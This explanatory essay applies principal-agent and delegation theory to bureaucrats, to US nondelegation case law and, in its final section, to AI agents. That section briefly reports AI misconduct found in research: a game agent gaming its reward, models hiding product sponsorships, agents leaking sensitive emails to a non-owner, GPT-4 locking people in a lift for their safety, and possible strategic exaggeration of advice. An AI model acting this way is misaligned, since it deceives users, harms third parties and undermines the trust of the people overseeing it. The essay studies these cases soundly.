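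The researchers randomly assigned the officers to four groups. The first got more autonomy, including cash for small purchases and a shorter list of documents that auditors could require. The second could earn bonuses for good value, the third got both changes, and the fourth got neither.

Autonomy alone lowered prices by about 9 percent for goods of the same quality, while bonuses had little effect overall. Autonomy lowered prices most in districts where auditors tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses worked better in districts where such delays were uncommon, presumably because officers could then act on the incentive.

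This is strong evidence that checks can do harm, because officers were randomly assigned more autonomy. It does not show that officers need no monitoring, since those with more autonomy still had to account for their purchases and the researchers were recording what everyone paid. In *Autonomy*, a VoxDev summary of the study, the researchers suggest combining autonomy with rigorous audits after the purchase. They think checks before it probably do more harm than good in many places.

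Rasul and Rogger (2013), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, found a similar pattern in Nigeria. They asked officials in 63 government organisations how managers treated their staff, and compared the answers with engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects, such as roads and wells, 38 percent of which never started. Organisations that gave staff more autonomy completed more projects, while a one-standard-deviation increase in incentives and monitoring was associated with completion rates about 14 percent lower.

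Rasul and Rogger suggest that incentives led officials to neglect tasks that managers did not measure, and that managers judged performance too subjectively. Causation could also run the other way, since a ministry that keeps failing to finish projects may start to monitor its staff more closely. In *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, Rasul, Rogger and Williams found the same pattern across 3,600 projects in Ghana. The Nigerian result is therefore less likely to be a fluke, but failing ministries might tighten monitoring in both countries.

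Monitoring works better against theft. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken studied road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Government auditors normally examined about 4 percent of such projects. In randomly chosen villages, officials learned in advance that auditors would certainly examine theirs. Engineers later estimated what each road should have cost, and the share of spending that had gone missing was about 8 percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit. Both sides can define theft in advance, and Aghion and Tirole also expect monitoring to help with that kind of misconduct.

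### More inspections or better aimed ones

An order to inspect more often takes away some of an inspector's freedom to decide where to look. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) studied this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for 480 industrial plants, chosen at random from 960, and also assigned the extra visits at random.

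The plants that received extra visits complied only slightly more. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections that inspectors chose themselves. When inspectors chose, they visited half the plants less than once a year but might make ten visits to a plant they expected to be among the dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the visits inspectors chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would.

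Inspectors can achieve such a gain without knowing much. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are very dirty, and a visit removes 9 units of pollution at a very dirty plant and 1 unit at any other. Twenty random visits reach two very dirty plants on average and remove 36 units. If inspectors can direct half of their 20 visits to very dirty plants, they remove 100 units.

The factor of three comes from a simulation, so it depends on assumptions about how inspectors chose which plants to visit and how the plants responded. The experiment shows only that extra random visits achieved little. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and could have reduced pollution further with better measurements.

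Weak enforcement probably contributed as well. *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the regulator took no further action in 83 percent of its decisions about how to respond to a plant. Even after a reading more than five times the legal limit, it took no further action about 70 percent of the time. Doubling the chance of detection will not deter many plants if detection seldom leads to a penalty.

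### When latitude leads to favouritism

In Hungary, giving public buyers more discretion made procurement worse. *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2024) studies a reform that let buyers use a more flexible procedure instead of auctions for contracts below a certain value. Many contracts were then valued just below the limit. If the limit were 100, for example, a buyer who expected to pay 104 might set the official value at 99.

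This makes a simple comparison of contracts on either side of the limit misleading, because buyers who want to favour a firm will deliberately place their contracts below it. Szucs therefore combined the reform with a model of how buyers choose a procedure. He concluded that discretion raised prices, led buyers to choose less productive contractors, and benefited politically connected firms. In *Discretion and political favoritism*, Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) found a similar concentration of construction contracts at such limits in the Czech Republic.

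Discretion does not always have this effect in Europe. In *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (2018), Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo found that the same firms won Italian public works contracts more often when buyers had more discretion, but that results were no worse and may have been better. Repeated awards can be a sign of favouritism, but they can also mean that a buyer has found a reliable builder.

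In the Hungarian case, a buyer who favours connected firms may be obeying his superiors rather than escaping their control, if senior politicians want contracts to go to their friends. Closer supervision by those politicians would then make favouritism worse. An auction helps because it limits both the buyer and the people who can put pressure on him.

### Who does the watching

The results from Pakistan, Indonesia and Hungary are easier to reconcile if we consider who monitors officials and what the monitors have to gain. In Punjab, the auditors' delays pushed up prices, so limiting their role helped. In Indonesia, the auditors came from outside the village and could expose theft that local officials preferred to hide. In Hungary, an open auction would have made it harder to favour a firm unnoticed.

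A separate experiment in Gujarat changed the monitors' incentives. The plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. According to IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*, each plant chose and paid its own auditor and could replace him after a year, and auditors falsified reports under these terms. The experiment instead paid auditors from a central fund, assigned them to plants at random and had others recheck some of their measurements.

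3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, reports that the independent auditors produced more accurate readings and that plants cut their pollution. The regulator then decided to change its rules for all audits. The same kind of plant hardly reacted to extra random inspections but did react to auditors it no longer paid. The auditors and plants were private firms, so the experiment is not direct evidence about officials, but officials who monitor other officials can have similar conflicts of interest.

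Whether extra discretion helps also depends on the kind of people an agency already employs. It is useful if most officials want to do the job well and unnecessary checks slow them down. In *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (2009), Bandiera, Prat and Valletti estimated that 83 percent of the waste in Italian public bodies' purchases of standard goods brought no benefit to the officials responsible. Heavy penalties would do little to reduce that kind of waste, because the officials were not gaining from it. If most officials were taking bribes, extra discretion would give them more opportunities to do so.

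### From routine tasks to making policy

In most of these studies, someone else had already set the officials' goals. A procurement officer in Punjab, for example, could choose how to buy paper, but everyone agreed that paying less for the same paper was better. An official who writes a limit on workplace chemicals has no such agreed standard, so her superiors may be unable to tell a poor decision from a good one they dislike.

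In a later article on the Ghanaian projects, *Management, Organizational Performance, and Task Clarity* (2021), Rasul, Rogger and Williams found that incentives and monitoring were less harmful when managers could define a task precisely in advance. Autonomy was more helpful when people could easily tell afterwards whether officials had completed the task. Policymaking usually meets neither condition, so monitoring looks less promising for policy work, but autonomy may also help less there than it did with wells and roads.

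Political disagreement should also matter more in policymaking than in procurement. A Democrat and a Republican can both want a repair contract to finish on time, but may disagree about whether to regulate a chemical. The 6 percent effect on cost overruns could therefore understate how differently officials behave when the policy is in dispute. Golden's study is closer to that situation. Most of the officials she describes still complied, although she had no comparable measure of how well they did the work.

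The Gujarat study bears on policy because inspectors who decide which factories to visit also decide how strictly the law applies to each one. Their choices concentrated enforcement on the dirtiest plants, which was probably what legislators wanted. If they had spared plants owned by their friends, the same discretion would have weakened the law without any change to its text.

The plan to remove job protection from about 50,000 US policy positions could provide better evidence about officials who make policy. If deterrence matters most, officials who lose protection should follow instructions more closely than similar officials who keep it, even if they oppose the president. If agreement matters more, the plan should affect compliance mainly by changing who leaves and whom the administration hires to replace them.

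## Should courts limit what legislatures may delegate?

Legislators can limit an agency's discretion in many ways but don't have to, so Lowi, Schoenbrod, and Aranson and his coauthors wanted judges to limit what legislatures may delegate. US judges have a basis for doing so in the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that Congress may not give its lawmaking power to anyone else.

The rule is hard to enforce because every statute leaves some decisions to the people who carry it out. Justice Antonin Scalia concluded that the debate is therefore "not over a point of principle but over a question of degree".

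### The intelligible principle

In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), an importer challenged a law that let the president raise or lower tariffs to offset differences between American and foreign production costs. The Supreme Court upheld it because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow. Under this test, Congress must make clear what general policy an agency must pursue and where the agency's authority ends.

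The Court has struck down only two statutes for failing the test, both in 1935. One let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas but did not specify when he should. The other let him approve codes of "fair competition", which trade groups could write for their own industries. Since then the Court has upheld even loose instructions, such as to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest" and to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health".

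Judges have sometimes narrowed a statute instead of striking it down. In 1980 the Court considered the law that tells the Secretary of Labor to protect workers from toxic materials "to the extent feasible". Justice Rehnquist thought Congress had used those words to avoid choosing between workers' health and industry's costs, and would have struck the provision down. Four other justices read the law to require the secretary to find a significant risk before acting, and voted to annul a new benzene limit because he had made no such finding. Their reading reduced the secretary's discretion but left the grant of authority in place.

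*Gundy v. United States* (2019) concerned a sex-offender registration law that let the attorney general decide how it applied to people convicted before it passed. The Court upheld the law five to three. Justice Gorsuch dissented, arguing that Congress may let others find facts and fill in details but must make the policy itself. Justice Kagan warned that if this law was invalid, "then most of Government is unconstitutional". According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), in *Gundy* four justices signalled support for a stricter doctrine, which led commentators to expect a revival.

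### A charge on phone bills

Opponents of broad delegation lost again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three on 27 June 2025. The case was about the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises communications services for people with low incomes, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. A 1996 law requires telecommunications companies to pay into the fund and lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decide how much.

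Each quarter the FCC divides the fund's expected expenses by the companies' expected revenue. For the first quarter of 2022 the result was 25.2 percent, so a company expecting $100 million in revenue owed $25.2 million, which it could pass on to its customers.

Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, argued that these payments are taxes and that Congress must set a rate or a cap for any tax. The 1996 law contains neither and requires the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" to support universal service.

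Kagan, writing for the majority, replied that the Court had already refused twice to apply a special rule to taxes, the first time in *Hampton*. She also thought requiring a numerical limit would be a poor test. A statute letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would pass, though it would hardly limit the agency, while a statute with a tight limit expressed in words would fail.

Kagan read "sufficient" as both a floor and a ceiling, because twice the money the programmes need would be excessive. This ceiling restrains the FCC only if the programmes have limits. She found those limits in the law's list of beneficiaries and its criteria for services, which must be affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already in use by a substantial majority of residential customers.

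In terms of the standard example of delegation, Consumers' Research wanted a fixed cap, while Kagan accepted one that changes with the facts. A changing cap makes better use of what the agency knows, but it works only if a court can tell when the agency has exceeded it.

In his dissent, Gorsuch argued that taxation is so great a power that Congress must set stricter limits on delegating it than on delegating other powers. He also pointed out that the FCC had long said it must consider all the criteria for services but need not find that a service meets each one. In his view, the majority had rewritten the statute to save it.

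The two sides also disagreed about whether the limits had worked in practice. Kagan reported that companies paid $7.4 billion in 1999 and $8.4 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation, which she called roughly constant. Gorsuch compared the fund's spending in 1998 and 2024 and found that it had nearly doubled after inflation, and he noted that the rate had risen from less than 4 percent to nearly 37 percent.

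The rise in the rate overstates how much the FCC's spending grew. On Gorsuch's figures, spending rose from $2.29 billion to $8.59 billion before adjusting for inflation, less than fourfold, while the rate rose more than ninefold. The revenue to which the rate applies must therefore have shrunk considerably, so the FCC would have needed a higher rate even if it had added no programmes.

Consumers' Research also objected that a private company prepares the estimates behind the rate and the FCC simply approves them. Kagan answered that, however often the FCC agrees with the estimates, they have no effect until it adopts them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court considered who had formal authority but not who had real authority.

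The FCC won the case but may have less discretion as a result, because it can no longer treat the criteria as factors to weigh against one another. The majority also declined to decide whether the law sufficiently limits the FCC's power to fund "advanced" and "additional" services for schools, libraries and health care providers, so another challenge could target those provisions. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, the three main opinions all stressed that acceptable discretion depends on how much power Congress grants, and lower courts may develop this idea.

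In a concurring opinion, Justice Kavanaugh argued that other recent rulings had already eased many of the concerns about broad delegation. He was more worried about delegation to independent agencies, and suggested that the Court either let presidents dismiss the heads of these agencies or apply a stricter test to the agencies' powers. A year later, the Court chose the first option in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

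### Who decides what a vague statute means

One of the rulings Kavanaugh had in mind was *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Under *Chevron* (1984), courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the judges would have read it differently. *Loper Bright* ended this practice and required judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

Suppose the words of the workplace chemical law could reasonably mean any policy from 3 to 6, and the agency wants 9. Under *Chevron*, the agency would choose 6. Under *Loper Bright*, a court chooses the reading it thinks best. If that is 4, the court has restored the bargain made by the coalition that passed the law.

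But the court may settle on 3, and Congress could not easily correct that either. The House, which wants 2, would block any increase, and the Senate and president would block any reduction. A court's mistake can therefore last for the same reason an agency's drift can.

Congress can still give an agency discretion by saying so, for example by telling it to define a term or to set "reasonable" conditions. *Loper Bright* mainly changes what happens when Congress is silent or unclear. Legislators who used to leave a point vague so the agency could settle it now have to grant that authority more openly, or risk having a judge settle it instead.

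### Major questions

The other development Kavanaugh mentioned was the major questions doctrine, under which judges presume that Congress has not delegated decisions of vast economic or political significance to an agency or president unless the statute is clear. Unlike the nondelegation doctrine, it allows Congress to delegate such decisions.

The Court set out the major questions doctrine most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency to base emission limits on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency used this phrase to set power plant limits that assumed a nationwide shift from coal to gas and renewable energy. The Court ruled, by six votes to three, that Congress had not clearly given the agency the power to make such a change, partly because the agency had rarely used the provision it relied on.

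In the standard example of delegation, a decision's importance alone is no reason to presume that Congress keeps it for itself. If every loss were ten times as large, the agency's knowledge would be worth ten times as much to the legislature, but its bias would also do ten times as much harm, so the best limit on its discretion would stay the same.

Epstein and O'Halloran's make-or-buy account gives the presumption more support, because legislators who settle the most important questions themselves are unlikely to have left a huge one to a vague phrase. But they can settle only the questions they foresee. Kagan argued in her *West Virginia* dissent that Congress writes broad laws partly so that agencies can respond to large new problems. The presumption is therefore most convincing when the Congress that passed the law was already familiar with the question.

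### The tariff ruling

Congress was familiar with tariffs in 1977, when it passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Among other things, the act lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" imports. In 2025 President Trump used it to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on goods from all trading partners, with much higher rates for some. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent.

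In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (20 February 2026), six Supreme Court justices ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts noted that the act's long list of powers never mentions tariffs, and that the government could not identify another statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. The act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxes would make the act partly unconstitutional.

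Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. They stressed that no president had used the act for tariffs in almost fifty years, and that when Congress delegates power over tariffs, it does so explicitly and with strict limits. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

The case therefore limited the president without settling how far the doctrine extends. Kavanaugh had written in 2025 that the Court had never applied the doctrine to foreign policy or national security. Roberts and two other justices saw no reason to exempt tariffs on that ground, but with only three votes, their view was not binding. The *Harvard Law Review* comment had suggested before the ruling that challengers might find five votes more easily by arguing about the statute's meaning, which is what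 happened.

Defenders of the tariffs argued that a power to prohibit imports must include the milder power to tax them. Roberts answered that taxing is a different kind of power because it raises revenue. Legislators may also want to separate the two powers because a president who wants a modest tariff but can only ban a product will often leave trade alone, as in Anesi and Seidmann's example of a law that forbids compromises. The act here does leave the president some middle ground, because it also lets him use licences, but even those would not give him the revenue.

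### The case for limits

Schoenbrod wants courts to limit delegation so that legislators are accountable. Limits could also protect Congress from the ratchet that Gorsuch described, since a court can strike down or narrow a grant of power even if the president would veto a bill to take it back.

Congress lost an important check on the president's emergency powers after it passed the emergency act. In 1977 the two chambers could end an emergency by a joint vote that did not need the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot change people's legal rights in this way, and Congress later amended the law to require a resolution the president can veto. The president kept his emergency powers, so judges who read such a statute narrowly may be partly restoring the original bargain.

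Legislators may be too short-sighted to hesitate before granting power they cannot take back. In the earlier example, a Congress that cared about both periods would choose the detailed law over the broad one if the next president had a 90 percent chance of being hostile. Members who thought only about the next election would pass the broad law, and a court that struck it down would protect their successors.

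The major questions doctrine also puts the burden of passing a new law on the side that needs fewer votes. If courts let a president use an old statute for a new purpose, opponents need two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto of a bill to stop him. If courts refuse, he needs only enough votes to pass an ordinary bill, since he will sign it. This is probably the theory's best argument for the doctrine, and it applies whether or not the agency knows more than Congress.

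### The case against limits

Congress may fail to clear even that lower hurdle. In June 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Kavanaugh warned that a federal ban on evictions would need new legislation to continue past July. Congressional leaders could not agree on a bill and urged the White House to act alone. The administration extended the ban, and the Court struck it down. People who think Congress should approve any such policy will see this as the system working, while those who think the emergency called for action will object that the Court turned a disagreement in Congress into a decision to do nothing.

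Epstein and O'Halloran argue that judicial limits would make policy worse even when Congress does act, because legislators already divide decisions between themselves and agencies in the way that suits them best. In the earlier example of a bill with 100 questions, legislators settled the first 60 and delegated the rest because they would have lost more by settling those themselves. If a court made them settle the first 80, they would lose an extra 1 unit on question 61, 2 on question 62 and so on up to 20 on question 80, or 210 in total.

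The legislature would largely leave those extra decisions to committees, which may not share the full chamber's aims, or settle them by trading votes, as Congress did with the Smoot-Hawley tariff.

The 210 units measure what legislators lose, but the public's interests may differ. Forcing legislators to decide for themselves probably hurts everyone if they delegate to use expertise. But if they delegate to escape blame, the doctrine's whole purpose is to make that harder. Lavertu finds that Congress delegates less on the issues voters follow most. This is some evidence against blame avoidance as the general motive, and therefore against a general limit on delegation. Blame avoidance could still be the motive for particular laws, but judges would have to work out which ones.

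Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2002), in *Interring the Nondelegation Doctrine*, go further and deny that the Constitution contains any such rule. They argue that Congress uses its legislative power when it passes a statute granting authority, and that an agency acting within that statute is executing the law. On this view, members of Congress could not give away their right to vote on bills, but they may grant an agency as much discretion as they like. Posner and Vermeule also doubt that theories about legislators' incentives show that Congress delegates too much. Their constitutional argument does not resolve the practical problem that Congress may be unable to take back powers it has granted, because the president can veto a bill that would do so.

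Judges also have their own aims, and they hold office for life. A court that decides which questions are "major" has discretion that Congress can do little to control. Because agencies cannot predict which rules the court will strike down, they may avoid ambitious rules that it would have upheld.

### What happened in the states

The federal courts have struck down too few statutes under the nondelegation doctrine to show whether a stricter version would change how Congress writes laws. State courts enforce their own versions much more often. *If We Build It, Will They Legislate?* (Walters and Ash 2023) uses these state cases to test the "Field of Dreams Theory", which holds that legislators will decide more for themselves if courts limit delegation.

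Walters and Ash began with 4,001 state supreme court cases from 1830 to 2019 and kept the 1,668 that two trained readers both judged relevant. The courts had upheld the law about 81 percent of the time. They combined these cases with the laws passed in all 50 states up to 2012. Like Vannoni and colleagues, Walters and Ash used software to find the sentences that gave an agency authority. The software also measured features such as vague words and length.

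They then checked whether a state's laws changed in the two years after its courts upheld or struck down delegations, compared with other states at the same time. By some measures, legislatures delegated less when courts enforced the doctrine. They did not pass noticeably fewer laws, which is evidence against the fear that limits would stop them from legislating.

But the effect was small. Walters and Ash estimate that nondelegation cases explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in delegation. Elsewhere they use the same figure for a different quantity, the most that enforcement could be expected to reduce the tendency to delegate. Either way, other influences matter far more. The share of delegations in state laws has averaged 27.5 percent since 1950, and a 1.5 percent reduction would lower it to about 27.1 percent.

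An earlier study by Jed Stiglitz (2018), which covered state laws from 1990 to 2010, found no effect. Walters and Ash had more data and more measures, which also gave them more chances to find an effect by accident. Their main analysis ran 156 tests and reported those that passed a 10 percent threshold for statistical significance. If enforcement had no effect, about 16 would still be expected to pass by chance. The general finding of a weak effect is therefore more trustworthy than any single result.

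Walters and Ash even found signs that enforcement led legislatures to use more vague language, including wording that expressed hopes instead of commands. Legislators may have avoided phrases that openly gave an agency power while leaving it just as much to decide. If Congress did the same after *Loper Bright*, the vaguer wording would give more power to judges.

The study could still understate the doctrine's effect. In a state whose courts have always been strict, legislators may write careful laws from the start, so the courts rarely need to strike any down. Comparing each state with its own past would miss this lasting influence, just as counting punishments misses an agency that obeys because it expects to be caught if it disobeys.

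Walters and Ash could not test the major questions doctrine because state courts have seldom used it. Its effect on Congress may be quite different, since legislators can satisfy it by granting a power explicitly. An agency with an explicit grant today may have as much discretion as one that relied on a vague phrase before 2022.

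## Does the theory show how much latitude to give AI agents?

AI agents are software systems that take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out with little supervision. A vague instruction leaves an AI agent room to choose, much as a vague statute does for a government agency. Several writers have used the theory of delegation to ask how much discretion people should give these agents.

### Who has carried the theory over

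*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares AI agents with people working under incomplete contracts, which do not cover every situation. Designers train many AI agents with a reward function, a formula that scores what the agent does. OpenAI once rewarded an agent for earning points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

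Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that gaps between the reward an AI agent is given and what people want are routine, and have much the same causes as gaps in contracts. Nobody can foresee every case, covering more cases takes effort, and some of what people care about is hard to describe or check. Human contracts work anyway because law and custom supply the missing terms. For example, someone who orders peas does not have to write that he won't pay for rotten ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI agents that can fill gaps in the same way.

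Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers an AI agent that is given $100,000 to invest and told to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify the site, the customers or the methods. Under the common law, a human agent must interpret such an instruction as the principal would reasonably mean it, and sometimes must ask for clarification. Kolt thinks AI agents will need similar rules, but he doubts that incentives, monitoring and penalties will control them as well as they control people.

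In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) uses administrative law as a model. He suggests that people delegate to AI systems only for limited purposes and under something like an intelligible principle, require reasons for each decision, and let the public comment. For example, an AI system could propose how dangerous a new model must look before its developer has to run a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject that threshold. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and says the field still lacks the tools to find the best balance between usefulness and control.

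### Rules and judgment in developers' documents

Developers already have to strike this balance. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but says they can work badly in unforeseen situations. It therefore keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties, and leaves most other decisions to judgment. It also aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, which resembles the ally principle.

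Anthropic worries that training an AI model on a narrow rule can change its wider character, a reason for latitude that has no counterpart in the models of statutes. An AI model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this does not help the person, might learn to put protecting itself ahead of people's needs. In the standard example, a cap limits what the agency can do but does not change its bias. In training, the rule may also change the bias, so a developer cannot choose the rule and the bias separately.

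The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sets out whose instructions prevail. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build products on its models, then those from users. Text that the AI agent only comes across while working, for example on a web page, has no authority by default. For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the agent to keep to an agreed scope that covers which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and what needs approval. In principal-agent terms, this scope gives the agent discretion and sets ex ante controls on it.

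### A bias that nobody chose

An AI agent can have a bias without wanting anything in the human sense. If it consistently sets chemical limits 0.2 stricter than an informed legislature would, a cap at 0.8 has the same effect on it as on an agency.

Training produces an AI agent's bias, and nobody knows in advance what it will be. Suppose a principal thinks the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. The best cap is then 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, or about 0.71. The principal's expected loss is 0.047, compared with 0.083 if it decided alone. If tests could reveal the bias first, the principal would set the cap at 0.9 for the smaller bias or 0.6 for the larger one, which would lower its expected loss by about 0.005, to 0.042.

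Such tests are much more practical for AI agents than for agencies. A developer can give the system thousands of cases before it has any authority, and can repeat a case with one fact changed. But the tests can miss rare failures. If an AI agent gets through 3,000 test cases without a serious error, we can be about 95 percent confident that its rate of serious errors is below one in 1,000. That could still mean nearly 1,000 serious errors over a million decisions. The estimate also holds only if the test cases resemble the real ones and the system behaves the same way in both.

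Copies of an AI agent may also err together. Suppose each of 100 officials is equally likely to be 0.2 too strict or 0.2 too lax, independently of the others. Their errors largely cancel, and the office's average decision is typically off by about 0.02. If 100 copies of one AI agent replace them and all share the same 0.2 error, the average is off by 0.2. The forest rangers' shared training posed a milder form of this risk. However, a developer who finds the error can correct all the copies at once.

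### Uncertainty and the limits of competence

The uncertainty principle assumes that the agent's bias does not grow with the principal's ignorance, but this assumption is doubtful for AI agents. Kolt points out that they often fail because they lack competence rather than motivation, particularly on tasks unlike those in their training.

Suppose an AI agent's bias is 0.05 in routine cases, where the right answer lies somewhere in a range of width 0.2, and 0.6 in novel cases, where the range has a width of 1. The width of the best permitted range is the width of the uncertainty minus twice the bias, so it is 0.1 in routine cases. In novel cases, where the principal most needs help, twice the bias exceeds the width of the uncertainty, so the agent gets no discretion.

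One remedy is to have a person approve each decision, as Caputo suggests for safety thresholds. The agent then advises rather than decides. In the standard example, advice did worse than capped delegation because the agency would exaggerate if legislators discounted its reports. An AI agent might not respond to discounting that way. If it always recommends a limit 0.2 too strict, however people use its advice, they can subtract 0.2 and get the limit they want.

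But if training rewards the AI agent for getting the final outcome it recommends, the agent may learn to ask for more to offset the subtraction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system and its designer are in a strategic contest of this kind whenever the reward differs from what people value. A developer could test whether a particular AI agent adjusts its advice in response to the subtraction, and the result would help show whether advice or delegation is better.

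Human approval also has a practical limit. Kolt stresses that people use AI agents partly because they work faster and on a larger scale than people, so reviewing every decision properly would remove much of the benefit.

### How much do written principles leave open?

Detailed instructions can narrow an AI agent's discretion, but their effect depends on how the system interprets them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the language model GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during an epidemic, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later let them out, on the grounds that keeping them there risked doing more harm than good.

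The same researchers then tried to measure how much discretion written rules leave. They adapted 56 rules from an older constitution for Claude and had five language models judge whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For a rule requiring responses to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent of them.

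He and colleagues mainly measure disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the judges agree and rises as they split more evenly. A four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.72 bits, and a three-to-two split has 0.97. When the researchers told the models how to interpret five of the most contested rules, for example narrowly by the text or broadly by the purpose, disagreement generally fell. Entropy measures latitude more directly than the length of a statute does, because it depends on how readers apply the words.

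Even so, the count of contested rules overstates the disagreement. If each of five judges independently departed from the usual reading only 13 percent of the time, at least one would dissent in about half the cases. Agreement can also mislead, because models trained on similar text may share a reading that the rule's author never intended.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied discretion earlier in the process, when annotators compare pairs of responses and mark the better one for training. The researchers applied 21 written principles to two public datasets. In 15 to 20 percent of pairs the principles conflicted, so annotators had to decide which mattered more. In many other pairs no principle favoured either response.

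Even when the principles agreed on a response, human annotators chose the other one 29 percent of the time in one dataset and 14 percent in the other. Some of this apparent disobedience may be measurement error, because GPT-4o, a language model, judged what each principle required.

Buyl and colleagues also worked out how each annotator or model ranked the principles when they conflicted. The 21 principles make 210 pairs, and on the first dataset GPT-4o ordered about 35 percent of them differently from the human annotators. DeepSeek-V3, another model from 2024, ordered 53 percent differently. On the second dataset the figures were 25 percent for GPT-4o and 16 percent for DeepSeek-V3, so DeepSeek-V3 was closer to the human annotators there.

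Such a figure could serve only as a rough proxy for bias. It gives a reversal between two principles that seldom conflict the same weight as one that changes thousands of decisions. It also doesn't measure how much harm a reversal does, which a principal needs to know to set a cap. The reversal between the two datasets also suggests that a system may not have the same bias across tasks.

### Complaints and complete records

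Fire-alarm oversight works only if someone can see the harm. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes tests of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. A buyer who never hears of the cheaper product has no reason to complain, and neither does a user whose AI agent gets him a better price by misleading a seller.

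When someone does complain about an AI agent, the complaint can reveal more than a complaint about an official would. If one inspector misreads a rule, her colleagues may still read it correctly, but if one copy of an AI agent misreads it, the other copies probably do too.

Patrols also become more practical with AI agents, because a government can record every action an agent takes and a reviewer can rerun a case to see what would have changed the decision. A reviewer can't do the same with a human official, who would remember the first attempt. Caputo (2026) argues that AI could also make agencies themselves easier for courts and Congress to understand.

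Records of an AI agent's reasons are weaker evidence than records of its actions. Courts require agencies to give the real reasons for a decision, not ones they invented later. In his earlier paper, Caputo hopes that methods for examining an AI system's reasoning will eventually give a better guarantee that its stated reasons are the real ones than the law can get from human officials. Kolt is more cautious and calls it an open scientific question whether AI agents accurately report what they "know".

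### Principals the user cannot see

The user who gives an AI agent a task may not be its only principal. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that the companies that build AI agents are "shadow principals", with lasting but largely hidden influence over what the systems do for users. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, used the term a few months earlier to include advertisers and platforms as well.

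An agency also has several principals, but it and the public usually know who they are. A president can appoint an official who shares his views, but he cannot make every employee share them. A developer comes much closer to that kind of control over an AI system. OpenAI's ranking of instructions can settle an open conflict between a business and a user, but it helps less when the developer has already trained a preference into the system, because the user may never learn of the conflict.

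The ranking also works only if the AI agent follows it. Cheong and colleagues report a case in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information when someone other than their owner asked for them.

The chain of delegation is longer in government. *New development* (2026), in *Public Money and Management*, identifies three relationships in which an AI agent can worsen principal-agent problems: between the AI agent and the official using it, between senior officials and subordinates who use AI agents, and between the government and the private firms that build the agents.

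Small biases can add up along such a chain. Suppose an agency's leaders want a limit 0.1 stricter than the legislature does, their staff want one 0.1 stricter still, and the staff's AI agent adds another 0.1. Each principal would be wise to trust its own agent. But the legislature faces a total bias of 0.3, just above the 0.289 at which giving full discretion becomes worse than guessing. Biases in opposite directions would partly cancel, so the legislature needs to know every bias in the chain.

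### Without careers or penalties

Much of the theory is about motives, such as fear of dismissal or the wish to control policy. Kolt notes that AI agents do not respond to money or punishment unless someone builds them to. He adds that building in self-interest could create the conflict that the law on agents tries to prevent. Developers can train a system to avoid certain actions, but this is more like selecting and training officials than threatening them.

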